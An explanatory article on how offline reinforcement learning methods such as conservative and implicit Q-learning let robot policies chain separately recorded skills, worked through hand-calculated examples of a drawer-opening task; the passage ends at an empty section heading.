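# Compositional generalisation in learned robot policies: chaining skills from unlabelled data with value-based learning

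## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a learning system to handle new combinations of parts that it has encountered only separately. For a robot, the parts may be skills, which are short behaviours with a recognisable result, such as opening a drawer or grasping a cup. A robot that could chain its skills freely would need recordings of each skill, but not of every task that combines several. Robot-learning researchers do not yet know whether recordings of separate skills are enough, or under what conditions.

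*COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tests compositional generalisation with a robot arm and a drawer that has an object inside. In one set of recordings, the *task data*, the drawer is already open and the arm reaches in for the object. An older set, the *prior data*, shows the arm opening and closing drawers and, in the simulated version, moving other things around the table, but never touching the object in the drawer. In the test, the drawer starts closed and the robot must get the object out. No recording shows this whole sequence. A policy trained only on the task data has never encountered a closed drawer and fails, whereas a value-based method trained on both sets got the object out in seven of eight attempts on a real arm.

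### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, divides a task into time steps. The *state* s is the situation at one step. Singh and colleagues represent it with a colour camera image, 48 pixels square in simulation and 64 on the real arm, and their general set-up adds the gripper's pose and how far it is open. An image is strictly an *observation* of the state, since it leaves out details such as how stiffly the drawer slides. The *action* a is what the arm does next, given as eight numbers. Three shift the gripper, three turn it, one opens or closes it, and the eighth can return the arm to its resting position.

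A *policy* π is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until time runs out. The scripts that produced the simulated recordings ran for up to 30 steps, while the tests with the simulated drawer allowed 80, enough to open the drawer and then grasp an object.

The *reward* r is a number given after each step that defines what counts as success. In the drawer task it is *sparse*, meaning that it is 1 when the object is out of the drawer and 0 at all other times. Pulling the handle, or even opening the drawer all the way, gives a reward of 0. This is a large part of the difficulty, because no signal in the data marks opening the drawer as progress.

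The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 30 steps ahead is then worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, and one that is 60 steps ahead is worth about 0.55. A situation with the drawer closed is therefore worth less than one with it open, because the arm needs more steps to reach the object, but more than a situation from which the arm can never reach the object.

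A *Q-function*, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. With an accurate Q-function, the robot needs no explicit plan because it can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value. In front of a closed drawer, it moves towards the handle if that is the action that eventually leads to the object. There are two basic ways to learn a Q-function. *Monte Carlo* learning fits Q(s, a) to the return that followed in the recording. *Bootstrapping* fits it to r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward at this step plus the function's own discounted estimate at the next step.

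Ordinarily a robot would learn all this by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting. In *offline* reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner instead receives a fixed set of recordings and must find the best policy it can from them. The robot acts on that policy only after training ends. Because the learner cannot explore, it might have no way to find out that drawers slide open if no recording shows one doing so. The advantage is that old data can be reused. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. This robot could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without any new recordings.

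The main alternative is *behaviour cloning*, a form of supervised learning in which the policy learns to predict the recorded action from each recorded state. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes a widely used open-source library for robot learning, gives two practical reasons for using it. Nobody has to design a reward, and the robot takes fewer risks because it copies an expert instead of exploring. But cloning has no measure of which recorded behaviour serves the task. In the pooled drawer recordings, the arm opens drawers, closes them and sometimes puts things down in front of them, and a cloned policy learns to imitate all of these behaviours.

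Copying also becomes less reliable as the *horizon* H, the number of steps between the start and the goal, grows. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in states like those it trained on. Levine and colleagues restate a known result that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes in an episode grows with H²ε. This is because one mistake can take the robot into a state unlike any in the recordings, where the error rate ε no longer applies. With an error rate of one in a hundred and 80 steps, H²ε is 64. For a learner that can collect corrections in the states it reaches, the corresponding term is Hε, or 0.8. These are bounds, and real clones often do much better, but they explain why a skill that works well alone can fail at the end of a chain.

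### What goes in and what must come out

With these terms the drawer problem takes two lines:

- Input: prior data, a set of triples (s, a, s′), and task data, a set of quadruples (s, a, s′, r), where s′ is the state that followed.
- Output: a policy π that completes the task, including from starting states that appear nowhere in the task data.

"Unlabelled" means that the prior data lacks r. Nobody has marked which attempts at opening the drawer succeeded, where one skill stops and another begins, or which behaviours will be useful. Both sets consist of single steps, which the learner can treat separately because the standard framework assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A step in which the drawer slides open therefore gives the learner the same information about drawers whatever the arm was doing a minute earlier.

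One could avoid the problem by recording the grasping task from more starting states, such as with the drawer closed or blocked by a bottle. Singh and colleagues reject this as too much work, and the number of combinations supports their view. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different skills among n skills, so demonstrating every pair of 50 skills would take 2,450 sets of recordings. Demonstrating every chain of three different skills would take 117,600. Many of these chains are physically impossible, so the number needed is smaller, but it still grows far faster than the number of skills. At this scale, even tests cover only some of the combinations. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models on 50 separate simulated tasks and test them on 19 two-stage combinations, less than 1% of the possible pairs.

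### Three abilities under one name

Robotics papers use "compositional generalisation" for at least three abilities, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The drawer task requires a new sequence of known skills, as does the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, in which models train only on isolated tasks and are tested on one task followed by another. The obstacle in such tests is largely physical. The *handoff state*, where one skill ends and the next must begin, may look quite different from the states in which the second skill started in training. After the arm pulls a drawer open, the gripper is down by the handle and the drawer may be only partly open, whereas the grasping recordings begin with a fully open drawer and an arm at rest.

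Performing one known skill on a new object or in a new scene is a different ability from chaining skills. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that have handled certain objects and certain table heights and must now handle an unseen pairing of the two. As with skill chains, covering every combination takes far more data collection than covering each part. With N factors and k values of each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes to the scene, while covering each value once takes only about kN. For five factors with four values each, that is 1,024 changes against 20. But the robot does not have to do one thing to make another possible. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction explicit.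 It lists 22 kinds of change that a policy might face, including lighting, camera position, wording and the shape of objects, and sets aside the reordering of subtasks as a matter for longer tasks. A policy could do well on all 22 and still fail at a task that requires opening a drawer first.

The phrase can also mean following a new written instruction made of familiar words. *Riemann-1.0* (2026), a report on a robot control model, uses "compositional generalization" for tests of this kind, in which the robot knows the cubes and the plates but the instruction pairs them in a new way. Failures here often have little to do with motor skill. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, describe what they call a vision shortcut, in which the policy relies on the camera image, ignores the changed instruction and carries out a pairing from training. Wang, Wu and colleagues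 (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, found something similar when training data was sparse. Success on held-out combinations rose from 0.4% to 54.7% after further training with a single demonstration per task. One demonstration is hardly enough to teach a robot to grasp, so the policy probably already had the skills and the new wording had failed to trigger them.

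These categories overlap somewhat. Yang and colleagues count "pick the yellow cube" and "place it on the green plate" as two skills, so by their definition they also study new combinations of skills. In their tasks, however, only the objects and targets change, while the order of operations stays the same. In the drawer task, the order itself is new, and the robot receives no instruction that it could misread. The difficulty is that it has no recorded path from its current state to the reward.

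### Kinds of stitching

In *stitching*, a learner joins parts of different recordings into behaviour that none of them shows in full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual account, in which the learner combines the good parts of several recordings into a policy better than any one of them. This account fits the drawer example less well than it fits a collection of mediocre recordings, because every drawer recording could be flawless and the robot would still have to join two of them. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for offline methods, calls cases like the drawer "goal stitching". Its example is a robot that moves two objects in a row after recordings in which it only ever moved one.

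Their tests use *goal-conditioned* policies, which receive the present state and a target state, such as a picture of the object lying on the table. The data therefore needs no rewards. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines stitching for such policies as generalising to pairs of state and goal that never occurred together in training. The closed drawer and the retrieved object form such a pair, since the first occurs in the prior data, the second in the task data, and no recording contains both.

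How hard the join is depends on where the recordings meet. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, distinguish three cases:

- *No stitching.* The training data already contain complete runs, and the test merely asks for a new start and goal of the same sort. The robot has seen closed drawers opened and emptied, and now the object lies a little further to the left.
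- *Exact stitching.* One recording runs from the start to some intermediate state, and another runs from that same state to the goal. Every opening ends with the drawer fully out and the arm at rest, and every grasp begins exactly there.
- *Generalised stitching.* The recordings share no such state. The openings end with the drawer halfway out and the gripper on the handle, the grasps begin with the drawer fully out and the gripper above it, and the learner has to bridge the mismatch.

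In a separate distinction, Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *closed* if the robot can complete the combined task using only states that occur in the training data, and *open* if efficient solutions tend to leave those states. Opening the drawer fully, returning the arm to rest and then grasping would be a closed test, provided the recordings cover each of those stages. The test becomes open if the quickest solution is to reach in while the drawer is only half open and no recording shows the arm doing that. The label depends on the data as well as the task, so adding recordings of the arm reaching into half-open drawers would make the same test closed.

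Exact stitching can occur in an open test, and generalised stitching in a closed one. Bortkiewicz and colleagues devised grid puzzles that show both cases. In one puzzle, an agent learns to carry boxes from one quarter of a board to a neighbouring quarter, and then has to move them to the quarter diagonally opposite. The stitching is exact because the neighbouring quarter provides a shared state, but the test is open because an agent that moves one box ahead of the others creates an arrangement it has never seen. In the other puzzle, one or more boxes always start on their targets during training and none do in the test. Here the stitching is generalised and the test is closed, because each arrangement of boxes is familiar and only its pairing with the goal is new. Learners without bootstrapping stitched well mainly in the closed puzzle.

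Exact stitching is rarely possible with real robots. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own track, with a fly in an empty room, which hardly ever does. A stream of camera images has far more dimensions than the fly's room, so two recordings of the same drawer will almost never match pixel for pixel. By this standard, the 2020 drawer test involved generalised stitching, though its designers had brought it closer to exact stitching. Their drawer-opening script ended by returning the arm to its starting position, which Singh and colleagues believe made the two sets of recordings overlap more and so easier to join.

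## How value learning joins separate recordings

No drawer recording runs from a closed drawer to a retrieved object, but an opening can end in the state where a grasp begins. *Q-learning*, the basic method for learning values from recorded steps, uses such shared states to connect recordings. It applies one rule to every step, the *Bellman update*, which Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, writes as:

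Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The left-hand side is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. The arrow means that this estimate changes to the right-hand side or, with a neural network, moves some way towards it. The recording supplies s, a, the reward r and the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is the highest estimate among the actions a′ that the robot could take in s′. The update does not use the action that the arm took next in that recording. An opening after which the arm did nothing useful can therefore take its value from a grasp in another recording, provided that the grasp started from the state in which the opening ended.

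If V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s, the right-hand side becomes r + γV(s′). In the example below, the maximum covers only recorded actions. A real robot can also choose unrecorded actions, so offline methods need additional techniques to control errors in the Q-value estimates for those actions.

### Five states worked by hand

Suppose that the drawer task has only five states:

- C: the drawer is closed and the arm is at rest.
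- H: the gripper holds the handle.
- O: the drawer is open and the arm is back at rest.
- G: the gripper is on the object.
- L: the arm has lifted the object out, and the task ends.

The prior data contain C → H → O. These steps have no recorded rewards, so each is given a reward of 0, as Singh and colleagues did. The task data contain O → G → L, with a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on the last. The discount factor is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. One *sweep* applies the Bellman update once to each of the four steps, using the estimates from the previous sweep.

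| | V(G) | V(O) | V(H) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Sweep 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The first sweep changes only the value of the step from G to L. Its reward is 1 and nothing follows L, so the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The second sweep gives the step from O to G a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So far, only steps in the task data have gained value. In the third sweep, the step from H to O, which comes from the prior data, leads to a state whose value is now 0.9, so the step's value becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The fourth sweep gives the closed drawer a value of 0.729, and a fifth sweep changes nothing.

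The figure of 0.729 is 0.9³, the correct return for the run C → H → O → G → L, which no recording contains. The zeros in the prior data do not prevent this, because a reward describes what happened in one step and a value describes what can follow. Pulling the handle retrieved nothing, so its reward of 0 is accurate. (If some of the prior recordings had in fact completed the task, their zeros would be wrong.)

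*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives an everyday example of the same calculation. A commuter who knows the drive home moves to a new office building but still joins the highway at the same place. The commuter can keep the old travel-time estimate for the highway and only has to learn how long it takes to reach the entrance from the new car park. In the drawer task, state O corresponds to the highway entrance.

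One shared state can join many recordings. Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, explain that Monte Carlo estimates average over the recorded runs, while bootstrapped estimates average over every path formed by switching between recordings where they cross. If 100 recordings of opening the drawer end in state O and 100 recordings of grasping start there, the data imply 10,000 ways of opening the drawer and then grasping. The learner never lists these combinations, but stores a single value for O and uses it to estimate the value of every opening.

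Value learning cannot join the recordings if the software treats the end of every recording as the end of the task. In the example, the task ends at L, so nothing follows L and its value is 0. The opening recordings stop at O only because the script had finished, and a robot in O could carry on. If the software treated O as the end of the task too, it would set O's value to 0, and C would never gain any value. Singh and colleagues define no terminal states, so the update for the last step of a prior recording still includes the value of the state where that recording stopped.

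### Useless and failed behaviour in the data

The prior data in the drawer experiment also included drawers closing. A recorded step from O back to C, with a reward of 0, has a value of 0.9 × V(C) = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, while reaching for the object from O has a value of 0.9. Closing the drawer still has some value because the robot can open it again, but the detour adds three steps. The maximum at O therefore remains 0.9, and in this deterministic example V(O), V(H) and V(C) stay the same however many closings the data contain.

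The behaviour of a cloned policy depends on the proportion of each action in the recordings. If they contain five closings for every grasp, a clone in state O closes the drawer five times in six and reaches for the object one time in six. Each closing sends it through C and H again, so it wastes 15 steps on average before it first reaches for the object, and many episodes would run out of time. A clone that always took the most common action would never reach for the object.

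Bootstrapping alone is enough to join the recordings. If the learner replaced the maximum with an average weighted by what the recordings show, five closings for every reach, V(O) would fall to about 0.38 and V(C) to about 0.31, but both would still be above zero. The maximum removes the influence of the closings. Greydanus and Olah describe this as Q-learning pruning away all but the highest-valued paths.

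Failed attempts need no labels either. In simulation, the scripts that opened and closed drawers succeeded only 40–50% of the time, and nobody marked which attempts had worked. Suppose that half of the recorded pulls slip and leave the gripper on the handle. The estimate for pulling then settles at the average of the two outcomes:

V(H) = 0.9 × (0.5 × V(O) + 0.5 × V(H))

With V(O) at 0.9, this gives V(H) ≈ 0.736 and V(C) ≈ 0.663. Opening the drawer is worth a little less than before because it takes more tries, and the learner learns this from the recorded next states alone.

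Monte Carlo learning learns nothing useful from the prior data, because every return in those data is 0. Reaching for the handle from C has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and so does closing the drawer or waving the arm. The task data still give 0.9 for O and 1 for G, but every action recorded in front of a closed drawer has the same value, so the values don't favour reaching for the handle.

The arithmetic behind these zeros is correct. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) cites a textbook result on what each method converges to when it keeps its values in a table. Monte Carlo learning converges to the estimates with the smallest squared error on the recorded returns, while bootstrapping converges to those that would be exactly right if the world behaved as the recorded steps suggest. No recording that starts at C earned a reward, so an estimate of 0 fits those returns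 perfectly, but it is a bad guide to what the robot could do. The contrast is less sharp with neural networks, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that Monte Carlo learners do sometimes stitch.

### When the recordings do not meet

In a variation of this example, the opening recordings end with the drawer open and the arm still at the handle (state O′), while the grasps start with the arm at rest (state O). We assume for now that the learner stores a separate value for each state in a table. The task data still give G a value of 1 and O a value of 0.9. But no recorded step leaves O′, so its value stays at 0, as do those of H and C. *ASTRO* (2025), which proposes a method for offline reinforcement learning, describes this failure in general terms: when the data consist of fragments, reward signals cannot propagate across the boundaries between recordings.

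More recordings of the same kind would not help. If the data also contained closings that began in O′ and ended in C, the recordings would form a loop, but every value in it would remain 0 because no step would lead out towards the reward. A single recorded step from O′ to O, in which the arm lets go and returns to rest, would be enough to give O′ a value of 0.81, H 0.729 and C 0.656. In the 2020 experiment, the opening script ended with this movement.

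Even the zero at O′ depends on the initial value chosen before training. If all entries had started at 0.5, the entry for O′ would have stayed at 0.5, and C would have ended at 0.405 without any evidence that a path to the object exists. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that, for a learner with only the task data, a closed drawer has a value of zero or, worse, an arbitrary one.

With camera images, which almost never repeat exactly, the broken join is the normal case. In a table with one entry per image, every image would then have one recorded action and one recorded successor. Following the Bellman update along such a recording gives

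Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γ(r₂ + …)),

which is the return of that recording. Apart from whatever value the last image started with, Q-learning would produce the same numbers as Monte Carlo learning and would join nothing. Any stitching from images therefore depends on the network treating different images as alike. Bortkiewicz and colleagues state the condition directly: the value function must give similar values to similar states if value is to pass between recordings that never touch. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline reinforcement learning to scheduling, likewise counts two runs as joinable if they reach the same state or if the learned encoder maps their states to similar representations.

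The drawer system drew batches of 256 recorded steps at random from the pooled data, rather than sweeping through the data in order. For each step, it computed the right-hand side of the update with a slowly changing copy of the Q-network, then adjusted the Q-network's weights to bring its estimate closer to that value. An action consists of eight numbers, so the system could not list every possible a′ to find the maximum. Instead, it used actions from a second network, the policy, which learned to produce actions with high Q-values. Because all states share the same weights, an adjustment for O also changes the estimate for O′, by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents the two.

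A rough model shows what this does to the example. Suppose that the network gives O′ 60% of the value of O.

| | One shared state O | O′ and O separate, in a table | O′ and O separate, network at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(O) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V(O′) | – | 0 | 0.54 |
| V(H) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.486 |
| V(C) | 0.729 | 0 | 0.437 |

O′ does not have to match O perfectly. The values are too low, but the robot will still reach for the handle as long as its other options have even lower values.

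The true match does have to be better than the false ones. Suppose that in another prior recording the arm takes one step from C to put a dark box in front of the closed drawer. In a picture 48 pixels wide, the box looks rather like an open drawer, so the network also gives this state 60% of the value of O. Putting the box down is then worth 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486, more than the 0.437 for reaching for the handle. The two matches are equally strong, but the false one is fewer steps away, so the robot puts the box down and blocks the drawer.

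Bootstrapping makes such mistakes worse because it copies them to earlier states. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* calls this *leakage propagation*. A network that smooths over a sharp boundary between states also harms Monte Carlo estimates, but those errors don't spread from one estimate to the next. Greydanus and Olah show the effect in a small grid with a long wall. Their estimator averages over squares that are close in a straight line, so it mixes values from opposite sides of the wall. This makes both methods less accurate, but it affects the bootstrapped values far more. Neural networks tend to make the same mistake early in training, but they can learn from experience which states are really close. For the drawer, this would take recordings that continue past the misleading picture and show the arm reaching for the dark patch and finding a box.

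### What the join requires

The calculation does not refer to skills, so nobody has to mark where opening stops and grasping starts. The method needs no planner, because the Q-values already reflect the steps that follow. It also needs no model of the dynamics (a learned predictor of what each action will do), because every s′ comes from a recording. Singh and colleagues point out that people usually treat this kind of chaining as a problem for planning or for an explicit hierarchy of skills. Without a model, however, the learner cannot work out the effect of a movement that no recording shows, even one as simple as letting go of a handle.

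The method needs a usable handoff state. The value of the grasp has to reach the state where the opening ends, and the policy has to choose an action there that works. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) found that the policy can choose an action that fails even when the values are good. Their data resemble the drawer data. The expert recordings show a task being completed from a narrow range of starting positions, while the "play" recordings, which are easier to collect, only show objects being moved around. To succeed from other positions, the robot must use what the play recordings show to bring an object into the experts' range, then finish the task as the experts do.

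Standard offline methods mostly did this badly. On a task with a real arm and a lampshade, the method Huang and colleagues started from succeeded in 10% of attempts. Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the drawer result, never succeeded. The two results are only loosely comparable because the tasks and data differ, but the drawer scripts had at least returned the arm to a common pose.

In a test where the arm pushes an object across a flat surface, Huang and colleagues found that the learned Q-function was close to the true one near the data. Their robot picks the highest-valued of several actions proposed by a policy cloned from the pooled recordings, and the problem was that this clone proposed too narrow a range. In the drawer example, O′ may have a good value, and reaching for the object from there may have a high Q-value, but the clone will not propose reaching if the recordings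 show arms at the handle only pulling or resting.

Their remedy changes the clone but not value learning. When a pretrained vision model rates two recorded images as similar enough, the clone is also trained to take each image's action in response to the other. A further penalty makes it respond smoothly to small changes in the image. The clone would thus learn from O to "reach for the object" at O′. Success with the lampshade rose from 10% to 82.5%, and on a simulated assembly task from 16.3% to 70.7%. On a simulated threading task, which demands precision, it rose only from 9.8% to 22.7%, perhaps because an action taken from a slightly different position is not exact enough. Huang and colleagues warn that the user must know which parts of a task can tolerate this loss of precision, and that some of their recordings remained too far apart to join even with the remedy.

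## What the data must cover, and what happens outside it

The five-state example allowed only recorded actions. Even a large dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the actions a real arm can take, and the Q-network extrapolates values for the rest. Some of these values are far too high, and the maximum in the Bellman update selects them.

### Errors that the maximum selects

Suppose that in state O, with the drawer open and the arm at rest, the network's estimate for reaching for the object is correct, at 0.9. Ten unrecorded actions each have a true value of 0.5, but the network's estimates for them have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.96 on average, and in about six cases out of ten the robot would choose one of these actions over reaching for the object.

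Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose one unrecorded action in O, a sideways jerk of the gripper, has an estimated value of 1.5. No policy could earn that much, since the only reward in the example is a single 1, but the data include no recording of the jerk that would correct the estimate. V(O) becomes 1.5, which raises V(H) to 1.35 and V(C) to 1.215, when the correct values are 0.81 and 0.729. The error also changes the ranking of recorded actions. Closing the drawer from O now has a value of 0.9 × 1.215 = 1.09, more than the 0.9 for reaching, because the robot can return from the closed drawer to O, where the jerk is overrated.

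A robot that learns by acting would try the jerk, get no reward and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot correct itself this way, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add that only unfamiliar actions cause this problem during training. Each update uses only recorded states, so unfamiliar states matter only once the robot starts to act. Singh and colleagues chose conservative Q-learning for the drawer task because standard Q-learning is prone to overestimating unfamiliar actions.

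### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In the version used for the drawer, training minimises the average over all recorded steps, from both the prior and the task data, of

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ [ Q(s, a_rec) − (r + γQ(s′, a′)) ]²

Here a_rec is the recorded action, a′ is an action that the current policy proposes in s′, and the sum runs over all actions a. The parts work as follows:

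- The squared term on the right is the ordinary Bellman error. It pulls the value of the recorded action towards the reward plus the discounted next value.
- The log of the summed exponentials is a *soft maximum*. It lies a little above the highest Q-value in the state and depends mostly on the largest values, so minimising it lowers whichever actions have the highest estimates.
- Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) means that training also raises the recorded action.
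- The number α sets how much the penalty counts against the Bellman error.

Suppose a state has two actions, reaching (recorded, Q = 0.9) and the jerk (unrecorded, Q = 1.5). The soft maximum is log(e^0.9 + e^1.5) = log 6.94 ≈ 1.94, so the penalty is 1.94 − 0.9 ≈ 1.04. Its gradient with respect to the jerk's Q-value is the jerk's share of the summed exponentials, 4.48/6.94 ≈ 0.65. For reaching, the gradient is reaching's share minus 1, or 0.35 − 1 = −0.65. The penalty therefore pushes the jerk's Q-value down and reaching's up with equal strength. The gradients are equal and opposite because adding the same amount to both Q-values leaves the penalty unchanged.

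The push weakens as the jerk's value falls. When that value reaches 0, with reaching still at 0.9, the penalty is 0.34 and the weight is 0.29. If the value of reaching rises too far, the Bellman error pulls it back down. The jerk's value can be pulled back up only through the network parameters it shares with other actions.

On a real arm, the software has to estimate the sum from sampled actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues warn that these estimates become noisy when actions have many dimensions. They also prove that, for a large enough α, the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take is no higher than the policy's true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. The guarantee covers only the average, so the Q-value of a single recorded action can still be too high.

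### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem in another way. Their method, IQL, never uses the Q-value of an unrecorded action in training. It learns a separate network V(s) with the loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a_rec) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action is worth less than V(s), and 0 otherwise. Errors therefore have weight τ when the action is worth more than V(s), and 1 − τ when it is worth less. The V(s) that minimises this loss is called an *expectile*. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values, and as τ increases it moves towards the value of the best recorded action.

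In the earlier example, the recordings from O contained five closings (Q = 0.656) for every reach (Q = 0.9). With those two Q-values held fixed, V(O) comes out as follows:

| τ | V(O) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 |

As τ approaches 1, V(O) approaches 0.9, the maximum over recorded actions. An estimate of 1.5 for the jerk would have no direct effect for any τ, because the jerk never enters the loss.

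The Q-network then learns from r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues separate the two steps so that the method does not overvalue an action that succeeded by luck. If half of all pulls on the handle slip, an upper expectile taken over outcomes would give pulling nearly the value of a pull that always works. The squared error averages over slips and successes, and the expectile applies only to the choice of action.

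Finally, IQL trains a policy by cloning the recorded actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 10, the policy at O reaches for the object about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for plain cloning.

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ lowered IQL's total benchmark score by 16.2%. According to *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026), the best τ often depends on the task and the dataset, which makes it hard to choose without trying the policy on the robot.

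### When caution removes a useful join

Caution has a cost for stitching, because the step that joins two skills may be rare in the data. For a table of Q-values, setting the gradient of the CQL loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α (μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1)

where the target is r + γQ(s′, a′), μ(a) is the action's share of the summed exponentials, and π_β(a) is its share of the recordings in that state. The same ratio appears in the bounds of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues. An action that makes up 1% of the recordings can lose far more value than one that makes up half.

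With five closings for every reach, and targets fixed at 0.656 for closing the drawer and 0.9 for reaching, closing gets a higher learned value than reaching once α exceeds about 0.10. With 99 closings for every reach, this happens once α exceeds about 0.005. IQL has a milder form of the same weakness. At 99 to 1, V(O) is only 0.68 with τ = 0.9, and weighted cloning with β = 10 reaches for the object about one time in ten.

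Some even more cautious methods estimate the value of the recorded behaviour and improve on it only once. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such methods did very poorly on maze datasets that required joining parts of mediocre runs.

Caution conflicts most directly with generalised stitching. No recording shows the robot reaching for the object from O′, with the gripper still at the handle, but this might work, and a good network might extrapolate a sensible value for it from O. CQL's penalty pushes that value down whether or not the extrapolation is sound. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* describes the same limit in scheduling problems, where a conservative learner has no evidence for giving a high value to an action missing from the data.

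Caution can also lead to the wrong action. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two Q-functions that both fit the data. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. A common cautious rule is to adopt the function whose best value is lowest. Here that is the second, so the robot picks y. It then gets 0 instead of 1 if the first function is correct, whereas picking x would lose only 0.02 if the second is correct.

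### The coverage condition

In the theory of offline learning, the *coverage ratio* K measures how well the data suit a policy. It is the highest value, across all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy spends on a pair divided by that pair's share of the recordings. K is infinite if the policy uses a pair that the data lack. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, survey the results that hold when K is finite.

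In the drawer example, the good policy takes four steps. If we ignore discounting, each accounts for a quarter of its time.

| Recordings | C → H | H → O | O → G | G → L | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior data alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Task data alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Both, in equal amounts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both, with useless steps making up half | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
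| Nine prior steps for each task step | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |

Together, the two sets cover the good policy, although neither does alone and no episode contains the whole run. This combined coverage formally justifies stitching, under the standard assumption that lets the learner treat each step separately.

A method that compares whole episodes needs the data to cover much more. *Importance sampling* estimates a policy's return by reweighting recorded episodes according to how likely the policy was to produce them. Each weight multiplies one factor per step, so it can grow exponentially with the horizon. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a single state and two actions, chosen at random when the data were recorded. Each action makes up half of the data, so K is at most 2, but a random 30-step episode matches a given sequence of actions only about once in a billion times. The complete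 run never occurs in the drawer data, so importance sampling has nothing to reweight.

For cautious methods, Jiang and Xie give a bound of the form

shortfall ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √(K log(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

The shortfall is how much lower the learned policy's return is than the comparison policy's. V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded steps, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means that a constant factor is omitted. The bound depends on the ratio of K to n, so a dataset with K = 5 needs five times as many recorded steps as one with K = 1 to give the same bound.

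Without caution, the bound uses the largest K of any policy the learner might choose, because the learner can choose an overrated policy that visits any state. In a task that branches into two new states at every step, that largest K is at least 2^H, however the data are collected. With caution, the data only have to cover the policy used for comparison. If reaching into a half-open drawer would be quickest but no recording shows it, the guarantee still holds relative to the slower policy of opening the drawer fully.

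The join from O′ fails this condition because the good policy needs an action there that the data lack, which makes K infinite. Jiang and Xie describe a finer measure that compares Bellman errors instead of frequencies. If Q-values are a linear function of certain features, the data only have to cover the feature directions that the good policy uses. Reaching from O′ can then count as covered if its features are close to combinations of recorded ones. This gives generalised stitching a formal basis, but it assumes that closeness in the features reflects a real resemblance.

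### Why coverage is not enough

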